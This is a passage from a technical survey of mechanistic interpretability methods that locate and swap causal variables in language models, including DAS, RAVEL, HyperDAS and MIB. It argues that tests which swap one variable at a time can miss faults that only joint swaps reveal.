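The scores therefore do not show whether the handles work together. In one run of the single-stage version, the handle for the position changed layers 14, 17, 20, 21 and 23, and the handle for the letter changed layers 20, 21 and 24. Applying both would change layers 20 and 21 twice, and the calibration does not prevent those changes from interfering with each other.

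The two-stage handles would be easier to combine. In the same run, the position handle was in layer 17 and the letter handle was in layer 24. An experimenter could use them for the joint test of serial variables described earlier, in which the answer should depend only on the letter.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A handle may also change variables other than its own. For example, replacing everything a network represents about Paris with its representation of Tokyo would change the continent from Europe to Asia, but also the language and the time zone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that penalizes such side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

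Suppose a method finds a subspace that is supposed to encode a city's continent. The experimenter swaps that subspace from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of", and the model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap in a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, the model should still answer "French". The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the *Iso* score (for "isolate") is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The *Disentangle* score is the average of the two.

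Changing nothing would score about 50 on this scale, with an Iso score near 100 and a Cause score near 0. In Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, replacing the whole vector at the last token of the city or other entity scored only 40.5 on entities that were not in the methods' training data. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5.

Ordinary DAS has no reason to avoid side effects, because its training swaps reward only the intended change. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced *multi-task DAS*, which adds the other attributes to the loss:

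L = L(target attribute changes) + average of L(other attribute stays the same)

This raised the overall score from 56.5 to 60.1 on new entities, and from 57.3 to 65.6 on new prompts. For new cities, the Iso score rose from 51.3 to 89.8, but the Cause score fell from 73.0 to 57.1. Many of ordinary DAS's successful swaps apparently relied on directions that also affected other attributes.

Some pairs remained hard to separate, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. All five methods that used supervised training had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause is probably in the model. RAVEL treats the attributes as parallel variables, but a model might compute a city's language from its country. The two variables would then be serial, so changing the country should also change the language. A low Iso score may therefore mean that the assumed causal model is wrong, even if the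 method has found the right subspace.

RAVEL tests several variables but changes only one at a time. Each prompt is also about a single attribute, so no answer depends on two attributes together.

### Masks over neurons, components and features

Another way to search many sites is to start with all of them and learn which to swap. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues did this in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). They gave each of the 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in LLaMA-13B a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the component's base value, a weight of 0 replaces it with the source value, and anything in between mixes the two. They trained the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing many components, and then rounded them to 0 or 1. Applying the resulting *mask* swaps all the chosen sites jointly.

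The training swaps express *desiderata*, or requirements for the chosen components. Davies and colleagues wanted the components that fetch the value of x in sums such as x + y. Swapping in these components' activations from a prompt with a different x should produce that prompt's answer. The answer should not change if the activations come from a subtraction prompt with the same x.

Both requirements were necessary. A mask trained only on the first selected ten feed-forward blocks, nearly all of them late in the network. It passed 93% of the tests in which x changed but only 11% of those in which the operation changed, probably because these blocks carry the finished answer. A mask trained on both requirements selected nine attention heads and one feed-forward block, and passed 84% and 82% of the two kinds of test, respectively. It worked about as well on multiplication, which it had not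 been trained on.

To find several variables, researchers usually train a mask for each. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes three masks for a task about objects in labelled boxes: one for the correct object, one for the label in the question, and one for the object's position.

The same method can select neurons, principal components, or features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2-2B, Chang and colleagues' average scores were 0.725 with neurons, 0.857 with principal components and 0.756 with sparse autoencoder features. Masks over principal components were almost as accurate as the best PLOT handles in the table and took 15 minutes instead of 68.

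Principal components had done much worse in RAVEL, scoring 39.5. There, Huang and colleagues chose components that helped a classifier predict the attribute, without testing the effect of swapping them. The models and tasks also differ, but the gap fits the earlier finding that sites can contain information without having the predicted effect on the output.

### Letting a second network choose the tokens

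PLOT searched only the last token in Gemma-2-2B, and multi-task DAS searched only the last token of the entity's name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second transformer to choose the tokens for each pair of inputs, a source and a base. This transformer takes as input a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both inputs. It pairs tokens in the source with tokens in the base and constructs a subspace to swap between them. The experimenter still has to choose the layer.

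On RAVEL with Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 and multi-task DAS scored 76.0, but HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train. HyperDAS chose more than one token 53% of the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that also allowed token positions to vary between inputs. Both entries for finding variables extended DAS.

Such a flexible method may produce the right answer without finding a variable that the model uses. For example, it could detect which attribute the base prompt asks for, make an effective swap only when that attribute is the target, and earn a perfect score without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the prompt from the second network. They also penalized it for pairing one source token with several base tokens, and allowed only one-to-one pairs in the final test.

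For cities, HyperDAS usually read from the last token of the name in the source but wrote to the second-to-last token in the base. This is odd, because if a site represents an attribute, we would expect to read and write it in the same place. A version that treated the two inputs alike scored lower overall, at 76.9, but nearly all of the drop came from verbs, and it did slightly better than the original on cities.

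### Regions instead of directions

HyperDAS constructs a subspace for each pair of inputs, but the other methods use the same set of directions throughout the activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. They describe an activation vector x in region k as

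x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and z gives the position along them. The method, a *mixture of factor analyzers*, learns the regions without knowing which variable the researcher wants. A mask then selects which parts of the description to swap: the region itself, some of the positions within it, or both.

On RAVEL's continent attribute, this method scored 85.7 in Gemma-2-2B and 81.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above DAS at 84.2 and 81.1, but it scored below DAS for country and language. Two controls make the RAVEL results hard to interpret. Using only the centres gave almost the same scores in Gemma-2-2B, and so did replacing all the regions with a single one, which leaves only the directions.

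The swaps may have had little effect on the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continent score is 81 or 82 in every layer from 14 to the last. If the researchers swapped activations at the city's name, as Huang and colleagues did, a swap in the last layer could not affect the answer, because no later attention head would carry the change to the end of the prompt. The last layer's score would then be the share of tests in which the answer should stay the same. This would also explain why both controls matched the full method.

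The multiple-choice results do not have this problem. The method scored 80.2 for the position of the correct option in Gemma-2-2B, but only 39 with the centres alone and 35 with a single region. It therefore needed both the regions and the directions within them. DAS scored 92.0 on the same task.

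## Why tests usually change one variable, and what they leave untested

PLOT and RAVEL both test one variable at a time, as does most work on locating variables. The theory also allows joint tests. When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023, they defined a swap that can take the values of several variables from several sources. In the 2025 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues defined IIA over such swaps. Researchers mostly avoid joint tests for practical reasons, but some faults in an alignment show up only when two variables change together.

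### One variable, one source, one score

MIB, the benchmark that supplied the carry example, follows the usual practice of testing one variable at a time. Each entry in its competition for finding variables pairs one variable with one set of features at a chosen site. The features may be neurons, principal components, sparse autoencoder features or learned directions. To score an entry, Mueller and colleagues measure its IIA on a fixed list of input pairs, each with one base and one source. They exclude pairs where the network gets either input wrong.

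Mueller and colleagues say that the test extends naturally to several variables, but they report a separate score for each one. They also note that the score measures how well a single variable matches the network rather than how well the whole causal model does. A task about names in GPT-2, with one variable for a name and one for its position, comes closest to a joint test.

Later work has kept this format. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* uses the same score, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reran MIB's tasks in November 2026, still changing one variable at a time.

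### Position and answer in multiple choice

In one of MIB's multiple-choice prompts, the model reads that salmon meat is pink and then has to pick its color. The options are gray, black, white and pink, labeled A to D, so the answer is D. The causal model's two variables are the position of the correct option, here fourth, and the letter at that position, which Mueller and colleagues call the answer token.

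They use three kinds of source. One moves the correct option, another changes the letters, and a third does both. With the salmon question as the base, the causal model makes these predictions:

| Source | Source's answer | After swapping the position | After swapping the answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters A, B, C, D; third option correct | C | C | C |
| Letters E, Z, F, L; fourth option correct | L | D | L |
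| Letters E, Z, F, L; third option correct | F | C | F |

With the source in the first row, both swaps should give C, so the test can't distinguish the two variables. The source in the second row does distinguish them, but swapping position should leave the answer at D, so a site with no influence would pass the position test. Only with the source in the last row should each swap change the answer in a different way.

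The benchmark averages over all three kinds, so a useless site should score about 33% for the position. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tested random subspaces, which scored 33% in all three models.

The table below gives the IIA that Mueller and colleagues measured in the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets. The whole-vector swap replaces everything at the chosen token.

| Variable | What the swap replaces | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
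|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | DAS subspace | 93 (77) | 91 (77) | 100 (78) |
| Position | Whole vector | 77 (44) | 68 (46) | 99 (49) |
| Answer token | DAS subspace | 97 (95) | 100 (94) | 95 (86) |
| Answer token | Whole vector | 100 (61) | 100 (77) | 99 (35) |

The near-perfect scores in the last row are not evidence of a separate variable. The model computes its answer from the last layer's vector at the last token, so copying that whole vector from the source copies the source's answer, as the causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues call this success "logically guaranteed".

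The averages are more informative. In Gemma-2, DAS averaged 95% for the answer token, compared with 61% for the whole-vector swap, so DAS separated the answer from other information in many layers. It found the position in the middle layers, first at the correct option's letter and then at the last token. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the causal model was strong.

But they did not swap both variables in the same run. They fitted a 16-dimensional subspace for the position and, separately, a subspace for the answer token with half of the residual stream's dimensions, so the two subspaces may overlap. On average, a random direction would have half of its squared length inside the answer token's subspace. The separate scores would not show whether the subspaces overlap.

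### The carry

The results for two-digit addition were much weaker. In the best layer, DAS scored 35% for the carry in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1, while swapping the whole vector scored 35% and 45%. Averaged over all layers, DAS scored 31% and 54%.

Chance is about 25% here. Half of the pairs are random additions, and a site with no influence passes about half of them. The other half keep the tens digits the same but change the carry, so the answer should always change, and a site with no influence fails them all. Random subspaces in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* scored 26%.

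Mueller and colleagues described the Gemma-2 results as at chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggested that the results differ because Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. They also suggested that the models may lack a carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

Even the faint signs of a carry may come from a subspace that holds the tens digit of the answer instead. Suppose the base is 17 + 75 = 92, which has a carry, and the source is 11 + 71 = 82, which does not. Swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer from 92 to 82. Swapping in the tens digit of the source's answer would also give 82, so a subspace that holds only that digit would pass the test.

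Random pairs can distinguish the two explanations. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping the carry should give 32, while copying the tens digit of the source's answer would give 72. On random pairs, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" and conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit. A subspace that passed 80% of the carry-only pairs and 50% of the random ones would score 65% overall, so an average like Llama-3.1's doesn't establish that the model has a carry variable.

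Newer methods have not changed these results much. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reached 46% in Gemma-2 and 64% in Llama-3.1, and the one shared-task entry for the carry reached 65% in Llama-3.1. The published versions of MIB give different carry scores. This report uses those from the latest version, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reproduced from the released code.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a way to change the carry in Llama-3.1. They rotated the activation vector and then applied a more general linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. This worked much better than a rotation alone. But when they removed those two dimensions from layer 20, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before.

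They concluded that the swap had joined two unrelated directions, one along which activations differ between inputs with and without a carry, and another that shifts the answer by 10. The small drop is strong evidence that the model can add without this subspace, but it does not prove that the model does not use it, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Why researchers rarely run joint tests

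Researchers usually change one variable at a time partly because the number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of variables. With k variables, there are 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets of variables to swap. Five variables give 31 sets, and 26 of these contain more than one variable.

Each set of variables can also be tested on many combinations of inputs. Swapping k variables with separate sources takes k + 1 inputs, one base and k sources. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally defines a swap with the same number of inputs. With n possible inputs, there are nᵏ⁺¹ combinations. For example, 1,000 additions allow a million swaps of one variable, a billion swaps of a given pair, and 10¹⁸ swaps of all five variables.

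These numbers rule out testing everything, but they are a weak reason to skip joint tests. Precision depends mainly on sample size, so 1,000 random joint swaps would measure IIA to within about 3 percentage points, just as 1,000 single swaps would. Five variables also have only ten pairs, so testing every pair is manageable.

Choosing suitable inputs is harder. Ideally, the answer predicted for a joint swap should differ from the base's answer, from each source's answer, and from the result of swapping either variable alone. Suppose we want to swap the carry and the first number's tens digit in 17 + 25. We can take a carry of 0 from 30 + 47 and a tens digit of 5 from 58 + 31:

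| Run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Base, 17 + 25 | 42 |
| Carry source, 30 + 47 | 77 |
| Tens-digit source, 58 + 31 | 89 |
| Base with the carry swapped | 32 |
| Base with the tens digit swapped | 82 |
| Base with both swapped | 72 |

All six answers are different, so an output of 72 is hard to explain unless both changes worked. Hierarchical equality is a less clear test, because changing both relations should restore the answer for the base input.

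Careful pairing seems to matter less for training a subspace than for testing it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, training a subspace for the position variable at layer 17 of Gemma-2 on MIB's own pairs gave an IIA of 91.4%. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered it only to 90.1%. If the same holds for joint swaps, researchers could train on random combinations and select carefully only for the test.

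Joint failures are also harder to interpret. If swapping a and b together gives the wrong answer, the site for a or b may be wrong, the two sites may overlap, or the causal model may leave something out. Single swaps on the same inputs help narrow this down. If both succeed and the joint swap fails, the problem lies in how the changes combine. It therefore makes sense to test variables separately first and then together.

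Some experiments avoid interactions by choosing inputs in which they cannot occur. In its main tests of how language models add three-digit numbers, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses only sums in which no column produces a carry. This makes it easier to study each digit on its own, and the paper examines carries separately. But tests on carry-free sums cannot show whether the parts found for each digit still work when one column affects the next.

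### A fault that single swaps cannot find

The following network is a constructed example, not one that anyone has found in a trained model. Its task is to compute a AND b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. It stores a and b at separate sites. It also stores a leftover value, c = a AND b, which the causal model leaves out. The network then computes

output = ab + c(1 − a)(1 − b)

On ordinary inputs the last term is always 0, because c is 1 only when a and b are both 1. The network therefore answers every input correctly. But a swap changes a or b after the network has computed c, so c keeps its value from the base. With a = 1 and b = 1 as the base, we get:

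| Variables set to 0 | a | b | c | Causal model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network goes wrong only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A single swap cannot produce this state, because c is 1 only if the base has a = 1 and b = 1, and a single swap leaves one of them at 1. IIA is therefore 100% for both a and b, however many single swaps we try.

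A joint swap fails when a and b are both 1 in the base and the sources supply 0 for both. If all values are equally likely, this happens in 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 of cases, so joint IIA is about 94%. A test with equal numbers of swaps of a, swaps of b and joint swaps would give an overall score of about 98%, which many researchers would accept as a near-perfect alignment.

The fault is easier to see if we use only joint swaps that change both values. There are then four equally likely cases, one for each base, and the network fails in one of them, so IIA falls to 75%. We also need fewer swaps to find the fault. A random sample of 50 joint swaps has about a 4% chance of missing it, while 50 swaps that change both values have less than a one-in-a-million chance.

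Both alignments are correct in this network, since the sites hold a and b. The causal model needs changing because it leaves out c. We could confirm this by repeating the failed swap while setting c to 0, which makes the output correct.

Testing every pair would not catch every fault of this kind either. Suppose the network has k variables and should output 1 only when all of them are 1. Let c be a copy of that answer from the base input that the swap leaves unchanged, and suppose the network adds the term c(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ) to its output. This term is nonzero only if every variable was 1 in the base and is 0 after the swap. With five variables, 30 of the 31 possible sets to swap would have an IIA of 100%. Swapping all five would fail in only 1 of 1,024 random cases, or 1 of 32 if the test used only cases where every value changes.

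### When one variable hides another

Swapping a and b together in the AND network can reveal something new about how they combine, because the two variables are parallel. The position and the answer token are serial, so once a swap sets the answer token, the causal model no longer uses the position.

A joint swap therefore cannot show that we have found the right site for the position. If we replaced that site with one that has no influence, the joint swap would succeed just as often as a swap of the answer token alone. Adding joint swaps to a test could make a bad alignment look better. A useless site for the position scores about 33% on MIB's single swaps, but it would score 65% if half the test consisted of joint swaps that succeeded 97% of the time.

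The joint swap is still useful for checking the answer token. In Gemma-2, DAS found the answer token in nearly every layer. In the earliest layers, it must have found it at the correct option's letter, because the last token has no information about the options yet. But the activations there may represent only the letter printed in the prompt. In the salmon question, swapping in an F would then relabel the fourth option, and the model would answer F because the fourth option is still correct. The single swap would succeed even though the model had not yet computed its answer.

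We could separate these possibilities by writing F into that early site and then setting the position to second in a later layer. If the early site holds the answer, the model should still output F. If we have only relabelled the fourth option, the model should look up the second option's letter and output B.

### One source or several

In a joint swap, we can take all the new values from one source or use a different source for each variable. Using one source is simpler, and both Boundless DAS and the study of pronouns did this. But if the chosen sites together hold everything that affects the answer, taking all the values from one source has the same effect as replacing the whole vector. The network then gives the source's answer, which the causal model also predicts, so the swap succeeds even if we have divided the vector wrongly between the variables.

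The two-neuron AND network from the section on DAS shows how this can happen. Matching each input to one neuron is wrong in this network, because it stores the inputs along tilted directions. But taking both neurons from the same source replaces the entire vector, so the network gives the predicted answer for all 16 combinations of base and source.

When the two neurons can take their values from separate sources, one of the 16 combinations of sources fails. If the first neuron's value comes from (1, 1) and the second's from (0, 1), the causal model predicts "true" but the network outputs "false", as it did in the earlier single swap.

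A single source can still reveal some faults. In the constructed network with the leftover value c, we could take both a = 0 and b = 0 from one source. If c keeps its base value of 1, the network gives the wrong answer. But if the site we chose for b also contains c, the swap copies c = 0 from the source and hides the fault.

Using a single source also limits which values we can combine. In the Alpaca experiment, no price can be both below the lower limit and above the upper one, so setting both variables to "false" requires two sources, one with a price that is too low and one with a price that is too high. The causal model then predicts "no", but this combination never occurs when the network processes an ordinary input. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the alignment is faulty, or only that the swap has put the network in an unfamiliar state.

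## Networks in which several variables have been found and changed

A few experiments change several variables in one run. Others use a source in which the variables lead to different answers, so the output shows which of them the network relied on.

### A name and its position in GPT-2

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject of the second clause. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found four attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, that lower the probability of the subject's name. The heads carry one signal for the subject's name and another for whether that name came first or second in the opening clause.

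Mueller and colleagues built a causal model with these two variables. Its output is the indirect object's lead over the subject, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They swapped all four heads, using sources that reverse the name, the position or both, and fitted the formula

lead = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

Each signal is 1 if it matches the base and −1 if the source reverses it. For the sentence above, the formula predicts:

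| Source | Signal reversed | Mary's lead over John |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | none | 2.82 |
| John and Mary went, Mary gave | name | 1.29 |
| John and Mary went, John gave | position | −1.19 |
| Mary and John went, Mary gave | both | −2.73 |

Reversing the name lowers the lead by 1.54 and reversing the position lowers it by 4.01. Reversing both lowers it by 5.55, the sum of the two effects. Wang and colleagues had fitted a similar formula to their own data, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name.

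The predicted effects add up exactly because the formula has no interaction term. Two signals with two values each give four average leads, which the formula fits with three numbers. The remaining mismatch is the interaction, and a fourth term, position × name, would measure it.

Reversing the name alone still leaves Mary ahead on average, so a test that counted only the model's answers, without measuring logits, would mostly miss this signal.

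Mueller and colleagues then looked for a separate site for each variable. Using whole heads, the best split was three for the position and one for the name, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82 respectively. Using DAS subspaces within the heads lowered the errors to 2.20 and 2.08. An error of 2.08 means predictions typically miss by about 1.4 logits, almost as much as the 1.54-logit change in the lead that reversing the name should cause. Part of that error is probably ordinary variation between sentences, which two binary signals can't capture.

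They scored the two alignments separately, so the joint reversal tested the four heads as a block. It did not show that the two subspaces can take their values from different sources.

### Three signals in conflict

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models retrieve a word that a prompt has linked to another word. They wrote sources in which three signals conflict, whereas each source for GPT-2 reversed one or both of two signals.

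Suppose the base says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. The source pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The answers are "tea" and "pie". Just before the model retrieves its answer, the last token's vector might carry any of three variables, and each predicts a different result when the source's vector replaces the base's:

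| Variable | Value in the source | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pair in the list | second | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer word | pie | pie |

If the vector carried none of them, the model should still answer "tea".

Earlier studies had mostly concluded that models use the position, which explained the results well in lists of two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups, with two or three linked words in each. In Gemma-2-2B, the position determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the position were encoded only roughly.

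In the middle of the list, the word in the question or the pointer often decided the answer. The model relied mainly on the word if the answer came last in its group, and mainly on the pointer if it came first. This makes sense because attention only reaches earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot record "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" in the vector for "tea".

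The researchers combined the three variables in one causal model. If the position points to group p, the question's word to group n and the pointer to group a, then the score for answering from group i is

score(i) = w₁ × bell curve centred on p + w₂(n) × [i = n] + w₃(a) × [i = a]

A square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's average output probabilities for all 8,000 combinations of p, n and a, with 150 swaps for each, and tested it on held-out combinations.

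Agreement ranges from 0, for distributions that do not overlap, to 1, for identical ones. The full formula scored 0.95. A causal model that always answers from the group at position p scored 0.44, slightly below the score for giving every group the same probability. When the answer came first in its group, removing the pointer lowered the formula's score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the question's word lowered it only to 0.94. When the answer came last, removing the pointer lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.92, while removing the question's word lowered it to 0.75.

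These scores compare averages, so 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula leaves out some interactions that the researchers observed. When n was close to p, the question's word had a stronger effect and the position had a weaker one. When n was close to a, the pointer suppressed the effect of the question's word. The formula fits well without terms for these interactions, so they probably have little effect on the average probabilities.

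The test needed inputs on which the signals conflicted. When the researchers made the position agree with one of the other signals, the model consistently gave the answer that both predicted. A causal model with only the position would have predicted those answers well, even in the middle of the list.

The result was still ambiguous because "pie" is both the word the pointer leads to and the source's answer. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which does not appear in the base. Swapping the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, but swapping the next layer did. So the vector at the earlier layer must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base.

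Each of these swaps replaced a whole vector with one from a single source. The researchers could write a source with any combination of the three values, so they didn't need a separate source for each variable. But this method doesn't show whether the variables occupy separate subspaces.

### When two places have to match

A pointer is useful only if something matches it elsewhere in the prompt. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found cases in which changing one side of such a match has no useful effect. They gave Llama-3-70B, a 2024 language model, short stories about two people. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

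In their causal model, each person, object and drink gets a label for whether it came first or second. The question about Carla and her cup retrieves the label "second", which then retrieves "coffee". To separate the two steps, the researchers used a source in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Replacing the last token's vector with the source's at layers between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the base. Replacing it after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The vector therefore carries the label in the earlier layers and the drink itself in the later ones.

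The model copies the labels for Bob, Carla and their objects to the drink's token, where they work like an address, and to the question, where they work like a pointer. It finds the drink by matching the two. If an experimenter swaps the labels at the people and objects before the model copies them, both the addresses and the pointer change but still match, so the answer stays "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues swapped the labels but held the drinks' vectors at their original values, so that only the pointer changed. Swaps between layers 20 and 34 then produced "beer". If they had not held those vectors fixed, the two changes would have cancelled, as they do in hierarchical equality, and the labels would have seemed to have no effect.

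A second experiment added a sentence saying whether one person could see what the other did. If Carla cannot see Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes his bottle contains. The researchers tried to change this answer to the name of the drink, using a source in which she can see him. They swapped the vectors for the added sentence, the vectors for the question and answer, or both:

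| Layers | Added sentence only | Question and answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | works | fails | works |
| 24–31 | fails | fails | works |
| After 31 | fails | works | works |

Judging by single swaps alone, the information would seem to disappear between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues explain this gap by a match between two copies of the same value, an address and a pointer. Swapping the added sentence changes only the address, and swapping the question and answer changes only the pointer, so after either swap the two no longer match.

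This test jointly swaps two sites for one variable. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the information moves gradually from the sentence to the question, so that neither site holds enough of it between those layers. Because both sites took their values from the same source, the test shows that the two changes work together but doesn't identify which part of each vector matters.

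### Matched and mismatched donors

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied addition and subtraction in the language model Gemma4-12B. They took the values for two sites from separate sources, which they call donors. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so to write 52 it must write the 5 first and still have access to the 2 at the next step.

The researchers first used DAS on the last token before the answer, at layer 43 of 48, and found 22 dimensions that control the whole answer. Swapping in the donor's values for these dimensions produced the donor's complete answer in 69–86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the arithmetic problem was text or an image.

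They then used the model's output layer to divide the 22-dimensional subspace in two. This layer has one fixed vector for each of the ten digits, and the differences between these vectors span nine dimensions. Nine of the subspace's dimensions contain all of its overlap with those differences, so they can directly favour one digit over another. We call these the *readout part*. The other 13 are perpendicular to all the differences and form the *hidden part*.

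The joint swap follows the DAS formula for several sources, which lets each part come from its own donor. The donors are *matched* if both parts come from the same donor and *mismatched* otherwise.

In one test, the two donors' answers shared a first digit. For example, the base answer might be 31 and the donors' answers 52 and 57. When both parts came from the 52 donor, the model wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. When the readout part came from the 52 donor and the hidden part from the 57 donor, it wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in 3.7%. The probability of the first digit was nearly the same whether the parts came from one donor (0.963) or two (0.965).

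A second test used two donors whose answers differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67. If the readout part determines the first digit and the hidden part the second, taking the readout part from the 52 donor and the hidden part from the 67 donor should produce 57, which is neither donor's answer.

| Readout part from | Hidden part from | Output 52 | Output 57 | Base answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
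| 52 | 52 | 74.5% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| 52 | 67 | 4.7% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 52 | base | 10.4% | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| base | 52 | 4.4% | 1.2% | 75.9% |

The model wrote 57 in about half of the mismatched swaps. Most of the failures were in the second digit, which followed the hidden part in only 57.7% of cases, while the first digit followed the readout part in 83.9%.

When only the hidden part was swapped (last row), the model usually wrote the whole base answer. The hidden part therefore does not control the second digit by itself, since the swap would then have replaced that digit and kept the base's first. It has a much larger effect when the readout part changes too.

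This may be because the rest of the network still carries information about the base answer. The model can use this information to complete the number if it writes the base's first digit. If it writes a different first digit, the information no longer fits, and the model may rely more on the hidden part.

The researchers also checked when the hidden part has its effect. They made the mismatched swap before the first digit, gave the model the first digit that both donors shared, and changed nothing else. The second digit of the hidden part's donor became the model's top choice in 77.6% of cases. This effect must have come from the altered activations at the earlier token, which the model could still access through attention.

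Testing the hidden part alone would have missed nearly all of this, because swapping it alone gave the donor's full answer in only 3–6% of cases. Replacing the hidden part redirected the second digit in both models, but the result was weaker in the second, Ministral-3-14B. There, matched donors gave the intended answer in 28.6% of cases, and with mismatched donors the output followed the hidden part's donor in 31.3%.

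### Count and phase in recurrent networks

A recurrent network must carry everything it needs from one step to the next in a single state. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* describes small recurrent networks that read 1 to 20 tokens, followed by a trigger, and must then write the same number of response tokens and stop.

One causal model for this task has two variables. The *phase* indicates whether the network is reading or responding. The *count* goes up by one for each token read and down by one for each token written, and the network should stop responding when the count reaches zero. The variables interact, since a count of 5 becomes 6 at the next token if the network is reading and 4 if it is responding.

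In one 20-neuron network, the activations of neurons 12 and 18 closely followed the count. But swapping both activations gave the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors had no clear pattern, such as always being off by one. The test was strict because the network had to write every remaining token correctly and stop at the right time.

An alignment with a general invertible matrix, which allows non-perpendicular directions, did much better in the same network. It used one dimension for each variable and scored 82.6% for the count and 84.7% for the phase. The separation was incomplete, because the value along the phase's direction also varied somewhat with the count while the network was responding.

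This flexibility makes the alignments harder to interpret. The scores above 95% in the section on DAS were for a causal model with a count and a phase, in networks that read and wrote the same kind of token. In the same networks, a general matrix did as well with a rival causal model that has separate counts of tokens read and tokens written. The first model's count is the difference between these two counts, which may be why both alignments work. The high scores do not show which causal model better describes the network.

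The study swapped only one variable at a time. A joint test could interrupt the network while it is reading, replace its count with a count of 6 from one sequence, and replace its phase with the responding phase from another. If the two alignments can work together, the network should then write six tokens and stop. Whether they can is especially uncertain when their directions are not perpendicular.

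Such a test should also cover a range of numbers. In the networks whose reading and response tokens differed, swaps of the count became less accurate when the numbers were large or far apart. An average taken mostly over small changes would overstate how well the alignment works for large ones.

Small transformers trained on the same task recomputed the answer from the earlier tokens at every step instead of keeping a running count. Replacing the whole vector at the latest token after the first of two layers left their behaviour unchanged in 96.4% of cases. A causal model with a stored count would therefore be wrong for them, even though they solved the task.

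### A sum behind the months

The months task also involves a number that does not appear in the answer. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to swap one variable at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. Their further experiments showed that the subspace for the resulting month contains more information than the month's name.

For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. The researchers tested this by swapping activations between questions about months and ordinary additions. If the source is the August question and the base is any addition, the model should answer 14 after a swap at layer 18. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and the swap never made it answer with a month.

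Swaps between months questions cannot easily reveal this sum, because 3 and 15 both become March. Swapping from a months question into an addition problem distinguishes them. When Llama answered a months question wrongly, this swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

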